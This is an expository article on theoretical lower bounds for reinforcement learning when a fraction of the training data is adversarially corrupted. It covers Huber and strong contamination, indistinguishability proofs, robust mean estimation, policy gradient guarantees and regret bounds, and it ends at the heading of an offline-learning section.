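# How much performance corrupted data must cost in reinforcement learning: lower bounds under ε-contamination

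## What it means for corrupted data to impose an unavoidable loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high total reward. Each record of that experience lists the situation the agent was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. Some records may be false. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, mention click fraud in online advertising and patients who do not follow their prescriptions as examples. A hostile party may also plant false records.

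More data and better algorithms can repair only some of the harm that corrupted data causes. A *floor* is a level of loss that every algorithm incurs on some problem, with at least a fixed probability, however much data it has. Theorists who prove floors usually treat the source of false records as an adversary who knows the algorithm and wants it to fail. An algorithm that withstands this adversary also withstands milder faults of the same frequency. But few real faults are aimed at the algorithm in this way, so a floor proved against the adversary may overstate the loss that random faults would cause.

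### Decision processes, policies and loss

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Take a delivery robot whose battery is either charged or low. Delivering a parcel on a charged battery earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low. Recharging earns nothing and fills the battery, while attempting a delivery on a low battery earns nothing and changes nothing. (Every probability in this example happens to be 0 or 1.)

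A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Deliver when charged, recharge when low" is one policy, and "always deliver" is another. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode, after which the process restarts. The *value* of a policy is its average total reward per episode. If the robot starts charged and H is 4, alternating between delivery and recharging has value 2, while always delivering has value 1. Some theorists instead let the process run forever and multiply the reward received after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then serves as the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

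The *suboptimality* of a policy is the value of the best policy minus its own value, with both values measured in the uncorrupted environment. In the robot example, always delivering has suboptimality 1. If a vandal rewrites the robot's log so that failed deliveries appear as successes, a policy learned from the log is still evaluated on how it performs with the real battery.

In *online* learning, the agent gathers its own data. The robot tries a policy for an episode, observes the outcome and adjusts before the next. Researchers usually measure its performance by *regret*, the suboptimality of the policies it used, summed over all episodes. In *offline* learning, the learner must choose a policy using only a fixed dataset that someone else collected, such as last year's log of a robot under human control. If nobody recharged the robot last year, no algorithm can learn from the log what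 recharging does.

### What the adversary may change

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly false data, supplies two standard models of corruption. Both have a parameter ε, the fraction of data the adversary controls. In *Huber contamination*, which dates from the 1960s, each observation is drawn from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and the adversary chooses Q. In *strong contamination*, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it, the adversary inspects n clean samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place.

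Suppose a shop collects 1,000 customer ratings and ε is 1%. Huber's adversary decides in advance how to generate fake ratings, and about ten of the 1,000 are fake. The strong adversary reads all 1,000 honest ratings first, then replaces the ten most favourable with hostile ones.

The strong adversary can delete points and see the sample before corrupting it, but for many purposes neither advantage matters much. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) considers deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, and shows that a sample large enough to withstand Huber contamination at a little over 2ε is also large enough, up to constant factors, for strong contamination at ε. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that seeing the sample first gives no essential advantage to an adversary who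 can only add points, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends this to adversaries who can also alter points. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) nevertheless establishes sharp separations, for testing a mean, between the number of samples needed against adversaries who see the sample first and against those who don't. These separations concern sample size, whereas the unavoidable loss is what remains even with unlimited samples.

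When estimating an average, ε is a fraction of the data points, but in reinforcement learning the unit can vary. It may be a single reward, a *tuple* of state, action, reward and next state, a whole *trajectory* (the chain of tuples from one run), or an episode of online learning. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses episodes, and lets the adversary interfere in at most εK of K episodes, at any or all of their steps. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses tuples, and lets the adversary replace up to εN of N tuples after inspecting them all.

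When episodes are long, it matters whether ε is the fraction of episodes or the fraction of tuples that can be corrupted. A dataset of 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each has 50,000 tuples. An adversary that can corrupt 1% of the episodes can falsify 500 tuples, all in ten episodes. An adversary that can corrupt 1% of the tuples can also falsify 500, but it can put each in a different episode and so affect half of the episodes. In general, if each episode has H steps, corrupting a fraction ε of the tuples can affect a fraction εH of the episodes, up to all of them. If one lower bound measures ε in episodes and another in tuples, they are comparable only after this conversion, even when ε has the same value in both.

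Corruption can also be bounded or unbounded. Unbounded corruption lets the adversary write any number, so a single entry of 1,000,000 among 1,000 rewards can shift their average by about 1,000. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when true mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise rarely takes large values, a reward far outside that range is almost certainly false. The learner can clip it to the edge of a slightly wider range, which essentially reduces unbounded corruption to the bounded kind. If genuine rewards are occasionally enormous, however, clipping also discards true information.

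In online learning, it also matters whether the adversary moves before or after the learner acts. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary see the action, the true reward and the true next state before deciding what to report. They note that in the earlier work on corrupted transitions, the adversary could react to past episodes but had to commit to its corruptions at the start of each new one, so a learner could protect itself by choosing actions at random.

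Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, measured how much the learner gains when the adversary must commit before seeing its action. A linear bandit is a one-step decision problem in which each action has d known features and its mean reward is a linear function of them. If the total corruption is C, the unavoidable additional regret is of order d·C when the adversary sees the action first and √d·C when it does not, a tenfold difference with 100 features. Only a randomising learner benefits, because an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can predict its action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) still lets the adversary see the action, along with the clean observation, and counts only clean rewards in the regret.

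### Two worlds that produce the same data

Nearly every lower bound rests on one argument. Suppose an adversary can, within its budget, make the data from two environments, A and B, follow the same distribution. An algorithm's output depends on the environment only through the data, so the policy it returns also has the same distribution in both. Now suppose every policy has suboptimality of at least Δ in A or in B. Then the probability that the returned policy is at least Δ suboptimal in A and the probability that it is at least Δ suboptimal in B add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half.

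In a simple example of the argument, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 − ε/2 in world A and 0.5 + ε/2 in world B. The learner studies a record of past flips, then either bets on heads, which pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or takes a sure payment of 0.5. On average, the sure payment is worth ε/2 more than the bet in A and ε/2 less in B.

Suppose Huber's adversary replaces each flip with probability ε/(1+ε), slightly less than its allowance of ε, always inserting heads in A and tails in B. The learner then sees heads exactly half the time in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, the true biases are 0.45 and 0.55, and the adversary replaces about 9.1% of the flips. The observed frequency of heads in A is 0.909 × 0.45 + 0.091 = 0.5, and the same calculation for tails gives 0.5 in B. If the algorithm bets with probability p, its expected loss is pε/2 in A and (1−p)ε/2 in B. The larger of the two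 is at least ε/4, and a learner that decides by tossing its own fair coin has an expected loss of exactly ε/4 in both worlds.

Without corruption, the learner could determine whether the coin's probability of heads is 0.45 or 0.55 by observing enough flips. After 100 flips, the observed frequency of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.05, which is too much to separate the two cases reliably, but after 10,000 flips it differs by only about 0.005. With corruption, the observed frequency approaches 0.5 in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart however many flips it observes.

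How far apart may two worlds lie before the trick fails? Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, answer in terms of *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For two coins it is simply the difference in bias. To hide the difference between P_A and P_B, Huber's adversary needs distributions Q_A and Q_B that satisfy

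(1−ε)P_A + εQ_A = (1−ε)P_B + εQ_B.

Rearranging gives ε(Q_A − Q_B) = (1−ε)(P_B − P_A). Since the distance between Q_A and Q_B cannot exceed 1, the largest possible distance between P_A and P_B is ε/(1−ε). For ε = 0.1 that is about 0.11, so contamination can make the coins above, which are at distance 0.1, indistinguishable.

To compute a lower bound, one finds the pair of environments within that distance for which a wrong choice causes the greatest loss. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that, up to constants, the error cannot fall below the larger of this loss and the error that clean data of the same size would leave. In small samples, sampling error therefore hides the effect of corruption. For the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions, the squared error is of order d/n from sampling n points and ε²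 from corruption. With ten dimensions and 1% corruption, the two are equal at about 100,000 samples, and more data beyond that point barely reduce the error.

An adversary limited to εn replacements, as in strong contamination, has to make sure that this is enough. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a *coupling*, which draws both worlds' outcomes from the same random number, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin shows heads in world A if the number is at most 0.5 − ε/2, and in world B if it is at most 0.5 + ε/2, so the two outcomes differ with probability ε. An adversary in A can imitate B by changing only the flips that differ. The number of these flips stays within the limit about half the time, and when it does, the learner sees the same data in both worlds and fails with probability one half. Zhang and colleagues therefore get a failure probability of at least 1/4 in their lower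 bound for online learning, where the coin decides which state the agent enters next. An adversary who acts in both worlds, making the coin look fair in each, needs only about half as many changes, so with many flips it almost never exceeds the limit.

### Benchmarks from robust statistics

In the simplest case, learning the value of an action means estimating an average reward, so the known limits on estimating averages are the natural standard for lower bounds in reinforcement learning. Diakonikolas and Kane note that no estimator is consistent under strong contamination, so some error remains however large the sample. The size of that error depends on what the statistician may assume about the clean data.

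Without any assumption about the distribution, the error can be unlimited. Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions in which the mean, x, has probability ε and every other single number has probability zero. Anyone with clean data can identify x as soon as it appears twice. But an adversary allowed to corrupt an ε fraction of the data can delete every copy of x, which removes all information about the mean.

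For data between 0 and 1, replacing a fraction ε of the points moves their average by at most ε, and the two coins, whose means differ by ε, show that no method can guarantee an error below ε/2. Gaussian data with variance 1 also have an unavoidable error of order ε, even under Huber's weaker model. The median achieves this error in one dimension. In many dimensions, the method that achieves it takes time exponential in the dimension, but fast algorithms come within a factor of √log(1/ε). That factor becomes unavoidable for the wider class of *sub-Gaussian* distributions, whose extreme values are no more frequent than a Gaussian's. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most σ², the unavoidable error rises to order σ√ε, because rare large values may then contribute much of the mean, and an adversary can remove or add them.

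| Clean data | Unavoidable error, up to a constant | At ε = 0.01, with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.1 |

None of the last three errors grows with the dimension d when error is measured as Euclidean distance and the same constant bounds the spread in every direction. This took effort to achieve, since taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order ε√d, which for 10,000 dimensions is a hundred times the optimum. Higher dimensions require more samples, on the order of d/ε² in the Gaussian case, but they do not increase the error that remains once there are enough samples.

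These results hold for ε below one half, and many need it to be smaller still. Every problem has a *breakdown point*, a contamination level at which no useful guarantee is possible. When half the data are false, the false half can be an exact copy of the true half, shifted elsewhere, so nobody can tell which half is genuine. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, propose returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is good.

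### Worst cases and easy problems

A lower bound on loss means that every algorithm loses at least that much on some environment in the class, though it may lose nothing on others. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and Huber's adversary controls 5% of the flips. The observed frequency of heads then lies between 0.285 and 0.335, which is well below one half, so a learner who trusts the record rightly refuses the bet. Chen and colleagues generalize this with a simple test for distinguishing two distributions that are more than 2ε apart. The test takes the event on which their probabilities differ most and picks the distribution whose probability for that event is closer to the observed frequency. Its two error probabilities add up to at most 4·exp(−n(D−2ε)²/2), where D is the distance between the distributions and n is the number of observations. For coins of bias 0.3 and 0.7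 with 5% corruption, 200 flips bring this bound below one in a thousand. The test does not require knowing ε.

A lower bound of order ε means that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss on every problem in the class. It does not predict that a particular system with 1% bad data will lose 1% of its reward. Corruption can affect regret more severely than the quality of the final policy. For tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions, Wei and colleagues prove that regret over K episodes is at most of order min(1/Δ, √K) + C, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best and C is the total corruption. A wide gap reduces the first term but not C.

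### From a corruption budget to a fraction

Work on online learning usually states results in terms of a total corruption budget C, while work on offline learning uses a fraction ε. If C is the number of corrupted episodes out of K, as it is for Lykouris and colleagues, then ε = C/K. For example, 100 corrupted episodes out of 10,000 give ε = 0.01.

Regret converts in the same way. If a learner picks one of its K policies at random at the end, the expected suboptimality of that policy is the regret divided by K. A regret of order √K + C therefore becomes a suboptimality of order 1/√K + ε. With a million episodes, 10,000 of them corrupted, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.01. As K grows, the loss tends to zero if C stays fixed, but settles at order ε if the adversary keeps corrupting the same share of episodes. A guarantee in which C multiplies √K is much weaker, because dividing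 by K leaves ε√K. For any constant ε, this term grows without limit, so the guarantee becomes vacuous once K is large.

Converting C to ε needs more care when C measures the size of the corruption. Wei and colleagues add up an amount for each episode, so C/K is the fraction of corrupted episodes multiplied by their average amount. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are corrupted by 0.5 each, then C = 50 and C/K = 0.005, although ε = 0.01. They scale rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1, but the corruption of one episode can count for as much as 2H, where H is the horizon. Corrupting a fraction ε of episodes can therefore make C as large as 2HεK, so a bound with no factor of H when written in terms of C may have one when written in terms of ε.

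## Online learning: a floor proportional to ε and the horizon, and how close algorithms come

In online learning, an adversary can interfere while the learner is still gathering data. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies an adversary that may corrupt up to a fraction ε of the K episodes and sees each action and its true outcome first. The paper proves a floor of ε/(2(1−γ)) on the performance lost, which is half of ε times the horizon, 1/(1−γ). It also gives algorithms that still learn when a constant fraction of episodes is corrupted.

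### A floor from three states

The proof uses two decision processes, M₁ and M₂, with the same three states and two actions. Every episode begins in state s₁. From there the agent moves either to s₂, where it stays and earns 1 at every step, or to s₃, where it stays and earns nothing. Only its action in s₁ affects how much it earns. Action a₂ leads to s₂ with probability 1/2 in both processes. Action a₁ leads there with probability (1−ε)/2 in M₁ and (1+ε)/2 in M₂, so a₂ is better in M₁ and a₁ is better in M₂.

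A wrong choice lowers the chance of reaching s₂ by ε/2. Since s₂ is worth 1/(1−γ) in discounted reward, the loss is ε/(2(1−γ)). With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, s₂ is worth 100, and the wrong action lowers the chance of getting there by one percentage point. It therefore costs 1 on a scale of 100. (The exact figure is 0.99, because the first reward in s₂ arrives one step after the start.)

The floor grows with the horizon because one corrupted transition at the start of an episode can determine the reward for the whole episode. The loss is a fraction ε/2 of the largest possible return, whatever the horizon. Some theorists scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1, which removes the horizon factor from this floor.

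The adversary makes the two processes indistinguishable by leaving M₂ alone and making M₁ look like it. As in the coupling of the two coins, let the same random number decide what happens after a₁ in both processes. With ε = 0.02, the agent then reaches s₂ in both processes 49% of the time, s₃ in both 49% of the time, and s₃ in M₁ but s₂ in M₂ the remaining 2% of the time. The adversary only has to change the episodes in that 2%.

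The adversary does not need to know the random number. In M₁, action a₁ leads to s₃ in 51% of trials. Each time this happens, the adversary can use its own randomness to send the agent to s₂ instead with probability 2ε/(1+ε), or about 3.9%, which changes the outcome in 2% of all trials.

The adversary might still run out of budget. If the agent takes a₁ in every episode, the number of episodes to change follows a binomial distribution with K trials of probability ε, and its mean, εK, equals the adversary's limit. When the mean of a binomial distribution is a whole number, it is also the median, so the adversary needs more than its limit at most half the time. With 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.02, it needs 200 changes on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the agent takes a₁ less often, the adversary needs fewer changes on average.

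Zhang and colleagues count the learner as successful whenever the corruption budget runs out. The budget lasts with probability at least 1/2, and in those runs the learner sees the same data in both processes, so it fails in one of the two processes with probability at least 1/4.

The floor of ε/(2(1−γ)) assumes that the learner commits to one action. As with the coins, choosing at random halves the floor, making the loss ε/(4(1−γ)) in both processes, or 0.5 in the example.

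An adversary that must choose its interventions in advance needs a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues consider an *oblivious* adversary, which, with a fixed probability, replaces the outcome of a₁ with s₂ without looking at the true outcome. To raise the frequency of s₂ from 49% to 51%, it must intervene in 3.9% of trials, because 0.961 × 0.49 + 0.039 = 0.51. In general, it must intervene in a fraction 2ε/(1+ε) of trials, or nearly 2ε. About half of its interventions fall on episodes that would have reached s₂ anyway, which an adversary that sees the outcome first can avoid.

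### What policy gradient methods guarantee

A policy gradient method improves a policy in small steps, each in a direction that raises its estimated return. Zhang and colleagues study a version called *natural policy gradient*. Each iteration runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and records the return that followed various state-action pairs. It then fits a linear function of d known features to these returns by least squares, and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest fitted values.

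The analysis assumes that the number of actions A is small and that the value of every policy is linear in the features, with a weight vector of length at most W. It also assumes that the learner can start episodes from an exploratory distribution ν over state-action pairs. For example, a robot that can begin an episode in any room does not have to find its own way to the distant ones. The *relative condition number* κ measures how thinly ν covers the states that the best policy visits, and it can be as small as 1.

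If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary natural policy gradient withstands them without any added defence. Its suboptimality is at most of order

W·√(Aκε/(1−γ)³).

The square root of ε comes from the least-squares fit. If a fraction ε of the data is false but bounded, the fit's squared error rises by an amount proportional to ε. The policy's loss depends on the error itself, so it rises in proportion to √ε. With 1% corruption, √ε is 0.1, ten times ε.

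A long horizon weakens this guarantee further. For problems with finitely many states, Zhang and colleagues give a bound without W, of order √(Aκε/(1−γ)⁵). In the three-state example, with the best possible κ of 1, this bound is 20,000, although no policy can lose more than 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops below 100 only when ε is under 0.0000005, or one false episode in two million. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is one in two thousand. At long horizons, the theorem describes how the loss shrinks with ε but does not guarantee a useful level of performance at 1% corruption.

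Unbounded false rewards defeat ordinary least squares, since a single reward of a billion can drag the fit anywhere. The *filtered policy gradient* algorithm replaces least squares with SEVER, a method from robust statistics. SEVER fits the data, works out how strongly and in which direction each data point pulls on the fit, and finds the direction along which these pulls vary most. It discards the points that pull hardest along that direction and fits again, until the variation is small enough to be natural. The resulting suboptimality is at most of order

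√(Aκ(W² + σW)/(1−γ)⁴)·ε^(1/4),

where σ² limits the variance of the true rewards. The squared error of the fit is now of order √ε, and taking the root gives ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% corruption. To halve this bound, one has to reduce ε by a factor of 16.

Part of the gap between ε^(1/4) and a floor of order ε arises because estimating even one mean has an unavoidable error of order √ε when only the variance of the rewards is bounded. The three-state problem does not capture this difficulty because its rewards are always 0 or 1.

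Both guarantees depend on the exploratory distribution ν. Without one, the learner has to explore for itself, so Zhang and colleagues adapt an existing exploration method. It keeps all its past policies, starts new episodes from the states they reach, and adds a reward bonus for state-action pairs whose features those policies have rarely covered. They prove a suboptimality of order d²ε^(1/7) for this method when the false rewards are bounded and the hyperparameters are chosen with knowledge of ε.

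The exponent 1/7 comes from balancing two losses. To explore well enough for a target accuracy α, the method needs a number of policies N that grows like d/α³. Corruption then adds a loss of order N²ε, or d²ε/α⁶. A smaller α reduces the loss from imperfect exploration but increases the loss from corruption. Setting α = ε^(1/7) makes both losses shrink at the same rate as ε falls.

If a whole episode earns at most 1 and we ignore all constants, this bound is below 1, and so informative, only when ε is below 1/d¹⁴. With two features, ε must be under 1/16,384, or about 0.006%. With ten features, it must be under 10⁻¹⁴, or one corrupted episode in a hundred trillion.

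The bound becomes vacuous when the product d²ε^(1/7) reaches 1, which happens at d = ε^(−1/14). At 1% corruption this is 1.4, so two features are already too many. Zhang and colleagues remark that the bound becomes vacuous when d reaches the order of ε^(−2/3), which at 1% corruption would be about 22 features. This does not follow from the bound, since the product is already about 228 with 21 features.

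The constants weaken the bound much further. In the proof, the term d²ε^(1/7) carries a factor of 256·H·W⁴/(1−γ)⁶, where H is an effective horizon. Even with a single feature, W = 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁸ for the bound to be smaller than the largest possible loss. The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero with ε in any fixed problem, but no real dataset is clean enough for the theorem to rule out even the largest possible loss.

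### Experiments on simulated robots

In practice the filter works far better than these bounds suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the learner controls bodies such as a walking humanoid. They built it on TRPO, a popular policy gradient method, and compared it with ordinary TRPO.

The adversary controlled 1% of the episodes. In these it reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a constant to draw the learner towards bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tried seven constants from 1 to 64 against each algorithm and kept the most harmful. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

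TRPO and its filtered version both learned well on clean data. Under attack, TRPO failed completely, while the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO does without an attack. In a separate demonstration with a constant of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards, but it still learned to run forwards when trained with the filtered version.

On the humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO withstood constants of 1, 2 and 4, which is consistent with the theorem about bounded rewards. The filter caught a larger share of the corrupted data as the constant grew, because very large rewards are easier to detect.

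These attacks are conspicuous, unlike the one in the lower bound. At ε = 0.01, the three-state floor is 0.5% of the largest possible return, too little to detect reliably with three seeds. The experiments therefore show that filtering stops one crude and very damaging attack, but not how much a subtle one would reduce the return. The practical filter also relied on an upper limit on ε, which the theoretical one does not need, and always removed twice that fraction of the data.

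### Regret bounds that grow linearly with corruption

Zhang and colleagues left open where the best achievable guarantee lies between ε and ε^(1/4). Later regret bounds resolve much of this question for bounded rewards. They add a sampling term, usually of order √K, to a term that depends on the total corruption C. When the bounds are divided by K, only the corruption term can remain as K grows.

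Whether the bound remains useful depends on how it grows with C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a term of order C² for corrupted transitions and poses a bound linear in C as an open problem. If C = εK, the C² term averages C²/K = ε²K per episode, which grows with the amount of data. At 1% corruption, it reaches 1 after 10,000 episodes.

*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) proved a linear bound the same year. If the learner knows the number C of corrupted episodes, its regret over K episodes in a problem with S states and A actions is at most of order √(SAK) + S²A + SA·C, up to logarithms. The paper also gives a matching lower bound. Averaged over the K episodes, the corruption term is of order SA·ε, which is linear in ε like the three-state floor but multiplied by the number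 of state-action pairs.

The bound of Wei and colleagues, of order √K + C, holds even when the learner does not know C. Its corruption term again carries a factor of SA. Their adversary is weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues because it must fix each episode's corruption using only the history of earlier episodes. Wei and colleagues also measure corruption more broadly. For each episode, they take the largest change the adversary makes at any state-action pair, whether or not the agent visits it, and multiply it by the horizon. Their theorem therefore does not show that a learner can achieve order ε against an adversary that sees each action.

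Wei and colleagues give two algorithms for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The computationally efficient one has a regret term proportional to √(K·Σc²), where c is the corruption of an episode and the sum runs over all K episodes. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of episodes by 1 each, the sum is εK and the regret term per episode is proportional to √ε, the same rate as natural policy gradient. The second algorithm achieves order ε but takes too long to run on large problems. At 1% corruption, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01.

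Efficient algorithms now achieve the better rate for contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the learner sees a description of the situation before acting. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) achieved it for linear rewards. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to general classes of reward functions and also treated Markov decision processes.

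Both works rely on weighted regression, giving less weight to observations from rarely explored directions. A false observation there can mislead the learner badly because there are few others to correct it. Both count corruption only on the actions the learner takes, so their guarantees hold even if the adversary sees each action before deciding what to falsify.

### Whether the floor grows with the size of the problem

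The three-state problem has only two actions, so we cannot use it to tell whether larger problems have larger floors. We can instead use a one-step problem with ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One action, chosen at random before the first round, succeeds 60% of the time, and the other nine succeed 50% of the time. The adversary wants to hide this difference over 10,000 rounds.

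As long as all ten actions look alike, the learner has no reason to favour the good one, so it tries it 1,000 times on average. About 600 of these trials succeed. The adversary turns 100 of the successes into failures, which falsifies 1% of all rounds, so the action appears to succeed half the time, like the others. At the end, the learner picks the good action with probability one tenth and otherwise loses 0.1, which is ten times ε.

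With two actions, the adversary could hide a difference of only 0.02 with the same budget, because the learner would try the good action 5,000 times. In general, with A actions, the floor is of order A·ε until it reaches the full range of the rewards. It grows with A because the learner tries each action fewer times, and an adversary that sees the action can use its whole budget on the few trials of the good one.

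This argument concerns the policy the learner finally returns. A lower bound on regret alone would not be enough, since a learner might lose a lot of reward while exploring and still return a good policy.

If the adversary must instead commit to its corruptions before the learner acts, it doesn't know in which rounds the learner will try the good action, so it has to prepare false results for that action throughout. To hide a difference of 0.1, it must corrupt about 10% of all rounds, and with a budget of 1% it can hide a difference of only 0.01. The floor no longer depends on the number of actions.

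Liu and colleagues show that distinguishing adversaries by whether they see the action is equivalent to having every adversary plan a corruption for each possible action in advance and measuring the damage in two ways. Their strong measure, C, adds up the corruption of the actions actually taken. Their weak measure, C∞, adds up the largest planned corruption in each round. In the ten-action example, the plan is always to lower the good action's average by 0.1. The good action is taken in 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds, so C is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and C∞ is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

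In linear bandits with d-dimensional features, the unavoidable regret is of order d·C or √d·C∞, depending on the measure of corruption. Liu and colleagues match both bounds with an algorithm that proceeds in phases. In each phase, it draws actions at random from a distribution that covers all directions of the feature space, estimates the rewards, and drops actions that look clearly worse than the best.

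The random draws are essential because every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order d·C∞ in some linear bandit, as Liu and colleagues prove. Earlier algorithms had a similar structure but fixed only how many times to play each action, which allows a predictable order of play.

The guarantee for natural policy gradient contains no explicit d because the learner is given an exploratory distribution ν. If ν concentrates on the states that the best policy visits, κ stays small however many other states exist. If the learner has to cover every direction of the feature space, κ can be of order d. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for the factor of d in their exploring method, and they leave open whether an algorithm can by itself find a starting distribution that keeps κ small. Their bounds depend on the number of actions in either case.

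In later work on offline learning, Zhang and colleagues contrasted a lower bound that grows with d against the best one then known for online reinforcement learning. The linear-bandit results considerably weaken this contrast, because a linear bandit is online reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon.

### Dimension and horizon together

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, prove a lower bound for linear MDPs that contains both quantities. In their setting the learner knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode, and must learn the transitions. The adversary sees the state and the action, and then alters the probabilities of the next state. For any dimension d of at least 2 and horizon H of at least 3, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

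(H−2)(d−1)C/64

on some problem, provided that K is at least of order dHC + H².

With 33 features and a horizon of 52, the bound is 25·C. If C/K is 0.0001, the average loss is at least 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, the three-state floor for ε = 0.0001 is 0.00005, fifty times smaller. When C is a fixed fraction of K, the condition on K holds only if that fraction is at most of order 1/(dH), so more data will not always make the bound apply. Above this level, the formula would approach or exceed the largest possible loss.

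The factor H comes from the way Ye and colleagues measure corruption, since the total reward of an episode does not grow with the horizon. They record the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state, so raising a probability from 0.4 to 0.5 counts as at least 0.25. For each of the H steps, they add up these changes over all episodes, and C limits each sum. The adversary can therefore use up to C at every step, or H·C in total. Relative to that total, the floor is proportional to d alone. This fits the earlier result for tables, where SA takes the place of d and the horizon appears only in logarithms.

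If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, as in the three-state problem, the loss is again larger by a factor of the horizon. Measured in episodes, the lower bound for an adversary that sees the actions should then be of order dε/(1−γ). The bound of Zhang and colleagues has the right dependence on ε and the horizon but lacks the factor d, which measures the size of the problem.

Ye and colleagues also give an algorithm whose corruption term is of order dHC, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the weighted data reasonably well and acts on the most favourable one. This means searching all candidate models, which is feasible only when there are few of them. They suggest practical approximations but leave them for future work.

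The results use C in different senses, so the same value of C/K does not always describe the same attack:

| Result | Problem | Adversary sees the current action | What C adds up | Average loss due to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Tables | No | Largest change at any state-action pair, times H | SA·C/K, times a power of H |
| Liu and colleagues, weak measure | Linear bandits | No | Largest change to any action | √d·C/K |
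| Liu and colleagues, strong measure | Linear bandits | Yes | Change to the action taken | d·C/K |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | Linear MDPs | Yes | Relative change in transition probabilities, limited at each step | dH·C/K |

In the settings studied by Liu and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, algorithms and lower bounds match at these rates up to constant and logarithmic factors. None of the matching algorithms is a policy gradient method, so these results don't settle whether policy gradient can improve on √ε for bounded rewards.

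### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the linear rate to harder problems. *Corruption-Robust Variance-Aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits Under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* allows rewards that are nonlinear functions of the features and have frequent extreme values. Its regret bound still has a corruption term proportional to C.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* studies linear bandits in which even the true rewards may change from round to round. Algorithms here usually estimate the reward of a rarely chosen action by dividing each observation by the probability of choosing that action. If this probability is 1%, a false reward of 1 counts as 100. An adversary that sees the actions can reserve its corruption budget for the rounds in which a rare action is chosen, which multiplies the budget's effect.

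Liu and colleagues had achieved a corruption term of order d·C, but with a sampling term of √(d³K). The new algorithm keeps the corruption term and reduces the sampling term to √(dK), up to logarithms and a factor for the number of actions. A learner with 100 features would need about a ten-thousandth as much data to reduce the sampling term's contribution to average regret to a given level. With a constant fraction ε of corruption, a loss of order dε remains, which the lower bound shows is unavoidable.

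The floors above all measure performance in the uncorrupted environment, where false rewards are worth nothing. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) belongs to a line of work that defines regret differently. It counts the corrupted rewards as real and measures how much more the learner could have earned from them. By that standard, the delivery robot would receive credit for deliveries that exist only in the vandal's version of the log. When there is a clear gap between the best action and the rest, the paper's corruption term is proportional to √C. If C = εK, then √C/K is √(ε/K), which vanishes as K grows, so constant corruption would leave no floor. This result does not contradict the floors above because it uses the other definition of regret.

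## Offline learning: why the floor also grows with dimension

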